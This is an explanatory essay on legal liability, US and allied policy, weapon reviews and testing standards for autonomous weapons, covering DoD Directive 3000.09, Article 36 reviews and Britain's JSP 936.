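American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for the armed forces' combat activities "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges held that a significant armed conflict was enough. They reasoned that Congress did not want sailors to hesitate in combat for fear of a lawsuit. They also saw little sense in compensating only the victims of negligence when war harms so many other innocent people. The government would have been immune even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

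The court rejected the claim against the manufacturers because "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to the targets of an authorised military attack. It said that Aegis was not there to protect "enemy forces or persons associated with those forces", and it applied this reasoning to a plane full of civilians.

The worry about hesitation is a good reason to give immunity to a captain with four minutes to decide, but a much weaker reason to give it to an engineer who has years to design a display or test a program. Off-the-loop weapons move more of the important decisions to the engineer, so the case for immunity should weaken as automation increases.

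A concurring judge noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates without acknowledging any wrongdoing. In 1996 it also agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. These payments depended on diplomacy, which offers little help to victims whose government has no influence over the attacker.

#### When a contractor can use the government's immunity

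In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected from such a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

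The court contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The air conditioner's maker can be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because nobody in government told it to leave the feature out.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limited contractors' protection further. A suicide bomber severely injured Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. Hencely sued Fluor, a contractor, for failing to supervise the bomber, who worked on the base. The justices held, by six votes to three, that federal law does not block such a suit when the government neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. The dissenters feared that trials would let state courts judge military decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against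 Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the decision also overturned broader tests that other appeals courts had used, though Congress could restore wider protection.

These decisions could matter a great deal for weapons that learn from data. If a contract requires software to recognise tanks 95 per cent of the time but leaves the training to the company, it looks more like the air-conditioner contract than the helicopter contract. The company would find it harder to argue that the government chose the defect. But the *Hencely* majority did not discuss *Koohi*, and Hencely was a soldier on his own side's base. A foreign civilian hit by an American drone would still have to persuade a court that the manufacturer owed her any duty of care.

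### Making the state pay without proving fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a different approach in her 2016 article "War Torts". A *tort* is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can seriously violate the law of war even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using it should then be liable without proof of fault. Investigators would have to establish whose weapon it was, what it did and what harm it caused, but would not need to find the guilty engineer or reconstruct what a soldier knew.

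States have accepted liability without fault for other dangerous machines. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

Liability would also give the state a reason to buy safer weapons. Suppose a thousand drones would kill twenty civilians by mistake, and a better camera on each drone would halve that number. If the state must pay $200,000 for each death, the cameras would save it $2 million, so they would be worth buying at up to $2,000 per drone. At $20,000 per death, that limit falls to $200. If the payments are too low, a rich state may treat them as a running cost.

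If a rule applied only to autonomous weapons, the state could deny after every strike that the drone had chosen its own target, and the victims would have to argue over technical details such as the drone's antennas and code. The state could also have a soldier approve each strike on a screen without really checking it, then claim that the weapon was under human control. Crootof later proposed a way to avoid both problems, which is for states to pay for civilian harm in war more generally, including harm from lawful attacks. That would be fairer to victims, who suffer the same injury from a shell as from a drone, but it would cost states much more, so they would be less likely to agree to it.

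Neither version works if the state refuses to pay. Ukrainians can already file claims for harm from Russia's wrongful acts in Ukraine with a Register of Damage in The Hague. Because the invasion itself was unlawful, the families in Zaporizhzhia may not need to prove who or what selected the propane tank. But the register only records claims and has no money to pay them.

### Advance control directives

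Compensation would not identify the people who made the decision. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests recording that decision in an *advance control directive* before the weapon is deployed. A commander would state what a machine may do when it is too fast for him to supervise or out of contact. The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which a patient states what treatment she would want if she became unable to decide.

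Before signing, the commander would go through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They could slow down a simulated attack that would take seconds, or speed up an underwater patrol that would take weeks, so that a person could follow each decision. Devitt argues that a commander can be morally responsible for the outcome only if he chooses freely, understands the situation and can act on his judgment. A commander who signed with incomplete information would not meet these conditions.

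The directive would describe the machine, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's aims and attitude to risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised, and require the machine to keep records for later review. Many of these entries are the kind of limits armies already set in advance. The main additions are the reasons for those limits and the name of the person who accepts responsibility.

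A directive could solve the problem of divided knowledge. The Molniya's commander would have had to sign a document listing both the petrol station and the propane tanks, so he could not later claim to have known about only one of them. If he knew the station was civilian, the document would be strong evidence of intent.

The directive would help less with an honest mistake. If it recorded a 2 per cent risk of hitting the wrong target, it would prove that the commander knew about the risk and accepted it, which probably isn't enough to convict him under Article 30. He might even use the careful paperwork to show that he had acted reasonably. The directive would make a conviction easier only in a court that punishes recklessness.

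Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. Wars are at least as hard to predict. Devitt answers that a machine can have a narrow set of functions and will not change its mind. This is a fair point about a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but not about a drone searching a town. A doctor can also notice when a patient's instructions no longer make sense, whereas a machine may follow outdated instructions exactly.

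The analogy is weakest on consent. A care directive has authority because the patient is deciding about her own body. A commander is deciding about other people, and the three who died in Zaporizhzhia had not agreed to the risk. He may become answerable for that risk by signing, but he can't accept it on their behalf.

Directives and liability without fault would work better together than alone, since directives identify who made the decision and liability without fault means victims are compensated even if that person committed no crime. Nobody would go to prison for some deaths even then, as happens with ordinary accidents in war. Both measures also depend on the state that used the weapon. That state would write and keep its own directives, so a foreign prosecutor might never see the relevant one.

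## When do national rules let a weapon act without a human?

US policy doesn't require a human to authorise every attack, though some US officers have believed it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said the military had no authority "to have a human out of the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong", and War on the Rocks also says no such requirement exists.

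The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive lets the military field an off-the-loop weapon if senior officials approve it twice. Several kinds of weapon don't need those approvals, including defences that fire by themselves under human supervision. The directive is an internal policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Human Rights Watch notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, and that no US policy covers autonomous weapons across the whole government.

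### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch objects that this leaves unclear what level is enough and who decides. For weapons that need senior approval, the officials who review the weapon decide, because they must verify that its design meets the requirement.

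The requirement concerns judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch by setting the weapon's limits. The 2023 text supports this reading. It requires reviewers to check that the design allows for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase missing from the 2012 text. The directive also defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further intervention and explains how to get them approved, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every shot. When the revised text came out, a Pentagon official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

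The revision also removed several references to "control". An official told civil society groups at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. The difference is large for an off-the-loop weapon, because a commander who sends a drone into heavy jamming may have used good judgment but has no control over the drone once the link fails.

A flexible standard lets the Pentagon require approval of each shot over a city while allowing automatic fire at missiles over open sea. But an official who wants to field a weapon can also describe almost any careful decision made before launch as appropriate, and outsiders have no fixed standard for challenging that claim.

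### Two approvals

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

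At the first stage, reviewers check whether the weapon will keep to its limits on time and area, whether its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the developers have a plan for realistic tests. At the second stage, they examine the test results. The tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review for the first decision and a full review for the second.

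An approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If the military substantially changes its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or expects substantially different enemy countermeasures, the weapon needs both approvals again. A drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would need a new review before hunting lorries in a town. Deciding what counts as a substantial change matters most for weapons whose software changes often. If engineers retrain a drone every two weeks, someone has to decide 26 times a year whether it has changed substantially.

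In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals.

### What needs no senior approval

The table applies the exemptions to several versions of the sentry gun, assuming that the US military wants to buy it.

| What the gun does | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only when a soldier approves, and has no automatic mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
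| Fires by itself during a mass drone attack on a staffed base, while a soldier can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
| Does the same, but has no stop button | Yes | Nobody can supervise it |
| Fires by itself at people near the fence, while a soldier can stop it | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Fires by itself at drones attacking an uncrewed boat, while a remote operator can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel |
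| Jams the drones' radio links by itself | No | Jamming is neither lethal nor kinetic (it does not work by physical impact) |

The exemption in the second row matters most in practice. It covers the defence of sites and platforms with people on them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", a description that fits the Phalanx and Patriot. The weapon must be operator-supervised and may select only materiel (equipment) as targets. A military aircraft is materiel even with a crew inside, so this condition would not have ruled out the Patriot shots that killed three airmen in 2003.

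The exemption depends on a human supervisor in the situations where supervision is weakest. An overwhelmed supervisor may be off the loop in practice, but the weapon stays exempt because its design includes a way to intervene.

There is still a good case for the exemption. People on a ship under missile attack may die without automatic fire. Exempt weapons also have to pass the Pentagon's ordinary tests and legal review, and militaries have decades of experience with these defences. But that experience includes fatal mistakes in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and senior reviewers could at least ask where crews will use the automatic mode.

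#### Defending machines without people

The wording of the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, added in 2023, does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. A supervised gun therefore has to meet fewer conditions on an uncrewed boat than on a crewed ship.

The moral case is weaker because the gun is protecting equipment. If it holds fire by mistake, a boat is lost instead of a crew, so under the threshold formula, firing should require greater certainty about the target.

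The supervisor may also be hundreds of kilometres away, connected by a link that an enemy can jam. The directive requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and its definition of failure lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. Read strictly, this could mean that such a gun qualifies only if it stops firing when its link fails. The directive does not state that rule explicitly, though it would be a sensible one.

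#### An almost invisible review

The Pentagon apparently went at least ten years without using the full senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed it, according to Human Rights Watch. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking about reviews without getting clear answers.

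The empty record has two plausible explanations. The prospect of a difficult review may have discouraged risky projects, which would be a success for the policy. Or developers may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. That might also be a success if they added real supervision, but not if they only added a stop button that nobody could use in time.

### What the 2023 revision changed

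| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | It must not select and engage new targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits within which a weapon must complete an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exempt supervised defences | For crewed sites and platforms | Also for uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
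| What tests must provide | They must "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | They must give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Urgent waiver of the senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | States no exception for the legal review |
| Mines and cyber capabilities | Excluded | Excluded |

*Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes the revision as a clarification without substantial changes. That is mostly right, but the missing sentence about lost communication links may be an exception.

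#### When contact runs out

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". A weapon that lost its link could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected, but it could not choose a new one. The 2023 version of the policy doesn't contain this rule.

The old rule was only a condition for avoiding the senior review, so the Pentagon could have approved a drone that broke it. The current text has a similar effect, though less directly. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from that review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed by an enemy has such a mode, so it needs both approvals.

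The 2023 text's main omission is a specific safety duty in the 2012 rule. Suppose a weak signal causes a drone's software to lock onto a second tank unintentionally. The 2012 rule required engineers to design the weapon so that this could not happen. The 2023 text covers the fault only through its general duty to minimise failures, which requires an acceptable level of risk rather than the lowest possible one.

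A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must break off or ask an operator. This requirement is broader than before, but loss of contact does not trigger it. Suppose the Pentagon has approved a drone that selects its own targets, and a commander sends it to hunt tanks in an area of four square kilometres for thirty minutes. If a jammer cuts its link after ten minutes, the drone can continue for the remaining twenty.

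The directive ties these limits to the intentions of the commander and operator and sets no maximum. So a commander who intended a ten-hour search of a whole district could comply, although the law of war might still forbid the attack.

#### Two criticisms of the wording

"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", as Human Rights Watch says, but it is also more accurate, because no test can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. How strict the new standard is depends on how much confidence the reviewers consider sufficient, and the Pentagon has published no figure.

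The organisation also worries about the change in how "unintended engagement" is defined. The term used to cover force that *damaged* unintended targets and now covers force *against* them. The organisation fears that the Pentagon will no longer count a strike as unintended if it hits the right target but also wrecks a civilian water supply. This objection is weaker, because both definitions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage.

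A more practical concern is that, in an emergency, the 2023 text lets the deputy secretary waive all the requirements, including the one that the senior officials have a completed legal review. The 2012 text kept that requirement even then. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon, so a waiver should not remove the review altogether. But the three senior officials might no longer have to see it before the weapon goes into use.

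### Mines, cyber weapons and targeting software

Neither version of the directive covers mines. A sea mine that releases a torpedo when it recognises the sound of a submarine selects its target in much the same way as the Harpy selects a radar, but it is exempt if the Pentagon classifies it as a mine. The law on mines still applies, but it was mostly written for simpler devices.

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, which could matter more as software becomes more independent. A program that spreads through an enemy's network and chooses which machines to disable may work for weeks without contact with its makers, and people can die if it shuts down a hospital's power supply. Other rules may restrict such a program.

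The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as software that picks out a target and sends its location to an artillery crew. The human who fires the gun may have little information beyond what the software provided. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system. That would bring much more of the actual decision-making under review. The Pentagon would also have to decide where such a system begins, since almost any military database could contribute to a strike.

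### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may already be out of date.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but it also requires that the AI they adopt be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so the definition, applied literally, would exclude weapons designed to work without contact. Given the memorandum's emphasis on speed, the Pentagon is more likely to accept monitoring before and after a flight.

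Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would protect soldiers and civilians from a hurried revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. In his letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming people in an allied country. That country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. An enemy must be able to predict a weapon's mistakes to exploit them this way, which is one reason to keep testing against realistic deception.

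*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a revised US targeting doctrine. Humans initiate action under the doctrine today, but it foresees that AI may do so later, under human control. The summary does not report that AI has permission to initiate action now.

#### Congress

In June 2026 the armed services committees of both houses of the US Congress approved draft defence bills with provisions on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would write the existing senior review into law. It would also require that operators can supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House draft is shorter and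 leaves more to the Pentagon.

The Senate wording could restrict off-the-loop weapons more than the directive does. A drone with no antenna, like the Molniya, would seem to fail, since nobody could supervise it. A drone whose radio an enemy jams is a harder case. If the requirement concerns only the design, the drone passes, just as a gun still counts as supervised when its operator is overwhelmed. The same draft urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, so it was probably not meant to forbid every weapon that might lose contact. Neither draft was law when Liang wrote that summer, and he thought the Senate draft's prospects were uncertain.

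#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and other robotic systems by bringing operators and engineers together and moving decisions and money closer to front-line units.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet fully established. A memorandum of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon still wants legislation from Congress, but says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress passes none.

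The announced plans don't change what a weapon may do without a human. But they could strain the senior review, because a command built for rapid changes will produce many modified weapons, and three senior officials must approve each substantial change to an autonomous weapon twice. The Pentagon could preserve the current level of scrutiny by adding staff to handle the reviews. It could also count fewer changes as "substantial" or grant more waivers, but either would reduce scrutiny.

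### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US policy doesn't prohibit off-the-loop weapons, so a supplier that opposes them can only refuse to provide the technology. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March, and the dispute became a legal battle.

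The June memorandum turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the contract rule as largely a response to the fight with Anthropic.

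The government has strong reasons not to depend on a supplier. A commander should not discover during an attack that the supplier has switched off the software, and voters cannot remove a company's management as they can a president. But a contract can exclude one use without letting the supplier switch off the software, and the government can buy from someone else if it dislikes the terms. The supplier may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. If it thinks a model is too unreliable to choose targets, the officials conducting a senior review should hear that before they approve the weapon.

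The directive does not use the phrase "fully autonomous." A ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches is autonomous under US policy, but many people would not call it fully autonomous. Unless a contract defines the phrase, the two sides could disagree about whether it covers such a gun.

### Britain, Ukraine, Russia, Israel and China

Other governments' rules are often vaguer about what a weapon may do when it loses contact or time is short. British defence policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A wider policy document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase "context-appropriate" allows much of the flexibility of the American term "judgment", although "control" sounds stricter. If a jammed drone is hunting tanks in a desert, a British commander could argue that setting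 its limits before launch was the appropriate involvement. British practice resembles American practice when time is short, since Royal Navy ships also carry the Phalanx.

Ukraine's official position is stricter about lost contact, because it says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. A drone that loses its link could still continue to a target its pilot had chosen. The reported test near Bakhmut and the former defence minister's account of testing in Crimea go further, since both involve systems that find targets themselves. A government can test such systems and still keep its policy against fielding them, but people near a test with live weapons are little safer for it.

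Russia has argued in United Nations talks that each state should decide what form human control takes, which permits almost anything when contact fails. Its reported practice goes further, because the V2U and some Molniya drones apparently have no communication link to an operator. Their developers decided in advance how the drones would act without human contact.

Israel's practice is clearer from its weapons than from its public statements. Soldiers reportedly still approve Iron Dome launches when time is short, whereas Trophy has to fire without human approval. The Harpy has for decades attacked radars without contact with an operator. The freedom Israel allows a weapon seems to depend heavily on its target, and seems greatest for weapons that attack rockets or radars.

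China's best-known official definition would exclude most of these weapons. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons as having several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Under that definition, a drone with a stop command is not a lethal autonomous weapon, even if the enemy jams the command at the outset.

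## What can reviews and impact assessments establish in advance?

Suppose an army launches twenty drones whose software mistakes snow-covered ambulances for armoured vehicles. If operators are watching the video, the first mistake may reveal the fault, and they can call back the other nineteen. If the drones have no communication link, all twenty carry on, and the commander may launch twenty more before anyone finds out. People can't step in when an off-the-loop weapon makes such mistakes, so they have to find the faults before launch.

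States have two main ways to look for problems in advance. A *weapon review* examines whether using a new weapon would be legal. An *impact assessment* is broader, and sets out whom a system could harm, how, and what will prevent it.

### How a weapon review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Some of the states that negotiated the Protocol wanted an international body to judge new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The idea attracted little support, so each state reviews its own new weapons.

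The article doesn't prescribe a method. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, considers the main steps self-evident:

1. Decide whether Article 36 applies. It covers new weapons, other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and new ways of using either.
2. Look for a rule about this particular kind of weapon, such as the treaty limits on incendiary weapons.
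3. If no such rule settles the matter, apply the general rules, including distinction and any human-rights or environmental law that binds the state.
4. Approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions. The reviewers judge its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts studying it and continues until it enters service. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's claims or another government's conclusions. A committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander can do the review, though Buchan doubts that a commander would have the expertise to assess complex AI.

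Buchan describes an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. But a commander can check the weather only at launch. If rain starts an hour later, when the vehicle is out of contact, the checklist helps only if the vehicle can detect the rain and stop firing. A reviewer's conditions for an off-the-loop weapon must therefore be built into its software.

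Buchan suggests that reviewers might require direct human control at all times if the technical experts can't show that a weapon is predictable. That requirement would rule out any weapon designed to keep attacking after it loses its link.

#### Few states, little publicity

The Protocol requires its members to review new weapons, but according to the ICRC, only 15 to 20 of the 174 states that had joined are known to do so. Others may conduct reviews without announcing them. The United States and Israel have not joined but review new weapons anyway, which the United States does as a matter of policy.

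*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) may be the best comparison of national practice. It covers nine countries and relies on questionnaires that the governments themselves filled in. States usually keep the reviews secret for security reasons. According to the ICRC's commentary, other parties to the Protocol can ask about a state's procedures. But they can't tell whether a committee has ever rejected anything just from knowing that it exists.

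A campaign group also called Article 36 warns that states may interpret the duty to review new weapons narrowly and reach inconsistent results, so unacceptable weapons could get through. It also argues that weapon reviewers should not be the ones to settle the wider ethical and political questions about machines that use force. The second point is stronger, because a reviewer who finds a weapon lawful has not decided whether anyone should build it.

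### When the weapon changes after its review

A review assesses a weapon as it is at one moment. The ICRC says that weapons modified after a first review also fall under Article 36, but states and lawyers disagree about how large a change must be to require a new review. Buchan would require one only for a material change, such as modifying a program that defends a state's own network so that it pursues attackers into their networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives.

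Buchan's test works well when engineers know what they have changed, but less well for software that learns. Retraining a drone to recognise a new tank may also unintentionally change how it classifies buses, and nobody can tell whether that change is material until someone tests for it. If drones also learn during service, identical ones may gradually come to behave differently from one another. A sensible rule would be to stop the software learning before launch, test every retrained version, and send any version whose behaviour has changed back to the lawyers.

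The weapon can also stay the same while its surroundings change. An army may train a drone's vision software on images of summer fields and then use the drone in a snow-covered town. Buchan mentions that an enemy could alter a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military transport. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and then fail six months into use.

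The US Department of Defense directive addresses this by allowing senior officials to approve a weapon for fielding only if there is a programme to monitor changes in its environment, data and use. Testers must also check that later updates have not weakened critical safety features. But monitors can learn little from a drone that sends nothing back. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through an imaginary targeting program and finds that the Pentagon's core guidance on testing software lacks some AI-specific content, which appears in supplementary guidance instead. Manufacturers may hold the best performance data, but the Lieber Institute article notes that contracts and trade secrets can stop reviewers from seeing it.

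Even good data may not show why a weapon works. Buchan argues that if nobody can explain how an AI system distinguishes soldiers from civilians, its success in tests may be "more luck than judgement". The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a rulebook better known as JSP 936, says, however, that tests can establish the overall level of risk even if nobody can explain a particular decision. How far this is true depends on the number and location of the tests.

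### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the weapon makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This value is the *95 per cent upper bound*. A weapon with a higher failure rate would be unlikely to produce a record with no failures, but any lower rate remains plausible.

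| Trials without a mistake | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong strikes this still allows in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A weapon that makes no mistakes in 300 trials may have an error rate far below the bound in the table, but the trials can't prove it. One mistake would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

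A clean test record is less convincing when it follows repeated attempts. A weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If engineers make ten versions with that same failure rate and run 300 new trials on each, the chance that at least one version has a clean record is about 40 per cent. Reviewers should therefore see the results of the failed rounds too.

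The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials consist of ten passes over the same tank on each of 30 days, the passes on any one day may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case the testers have only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent.

The biggest assumption is that the trials resemble the battlefield. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong thing 0.1 per cent of the time in clear air and 20 per cent of the time in smoke. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials if they are held in clear air. If one in ten of its real attacks then takes place in smoke, about 21 attacks per thousand will hit the wrong thing, twice the maximum that the trials seemed to establish.

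Testing in smoke would expose this weakness, but the number of conditions to test grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of enemy deception make 60 combinations. At 300 trials each, that is 18,000 trials. If engineers retrain the drone every two weeks, even 300 trials per version add up to 7,800 a year. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a program can lose an old skill while learning a new one (*catastrophic forgetting*).

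Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. JSP 936 warns that AI may rely on features of an image that people don't notice, so the software may recognise a simulated tank more easily than a real one, even if the simulation looks perfect to an engineer. An enemy will also look for situations in which the weapon fails and try to create more of them, so the situations it faces in use won't be a random sample.

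### Impact assessments and their military exemptions

Most rules on AI impact assessments come from civilian law. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many kinds of high-risk AI. They will have to describe:

- how they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
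- what harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints

These would be good questions about a drone, though the answers could still be superficial. Chiodo and colleagues call the Act's approach to human oversight simplistic because it doesn't account for the different ways a person can be involved. An assessor could record that a soldier oversees a weapon even if he can only halt it, and only while the link works.

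In any case, the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main alternatives have similar gaps.

| Rules | What they require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence; states may also leave out activities that protect national security |
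| White House budget office guidance to US agencies (2025) | An impact assessment for high-impact AI | National security systems, which by law include computer equipment that is an integral part of a weapon |

The EU's AI Act will require a council that uses AI to decide who qualifies for benefits to list the people it might harm, but it will not require this of an army that buys a target-selecting drone. The EU's lawmakers argued that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. That is a reasonable argument against applying consumer-style product rules to a missile, but Article 36 reviews are mostly secret and cover only legality.

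The United States wrote separate rules for national-security AI in October 2024. They required agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of high-impact uses and test them in realistic conditions, and they prohibited some uses. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set new priorities, including faster adoption, so the 2024 duties may no longer apply in full.

In a 2018 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them respects that right. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states, and this one doesn't specify how states should establish this. In the Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm, an "assessment" is an inquiry after an operation into whether it hurt civilians. Its findings could improve later weapons, but they can't prevent the harm under investigation.

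### Britain's rulebook

JSP 936 goes further than a legal review. A project team must identify everyone the system could affect, explicitly including civilians and "targets of military action", and assess the effect on each group. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must assess each one, so a drone's behaviour after losing its link needs its own analysis. The team must also constrain the system's behaviour, for example by limiting where it works, for how long, or what it does.

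The team then rates the ethical risk by its likelihood and impact. Individual parts of the armed forces can approve low-risk projects. The highest-risk projects go to the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The rating depends on the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. This is a serious weakness for weapons that lose contact. If the team counts an operator's stop command as a safeguard, the drone may receive a low rating and go to a more junior official, even though jamming would block the command. The team should rate the lost-link mode as if the command did not exist.

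JSP 936 also requires the ministry to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate". CSIS says this requirement has yet to be turned into concrete contract terms. The cover note describes the rulebook as in many respects an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It includes no list of forbidden systems, because the ministry thinks nearly any concept could be acceptable if the team delivers it responsibly. But it says the risks will be too great in some applications, where the ministry must not use AI.

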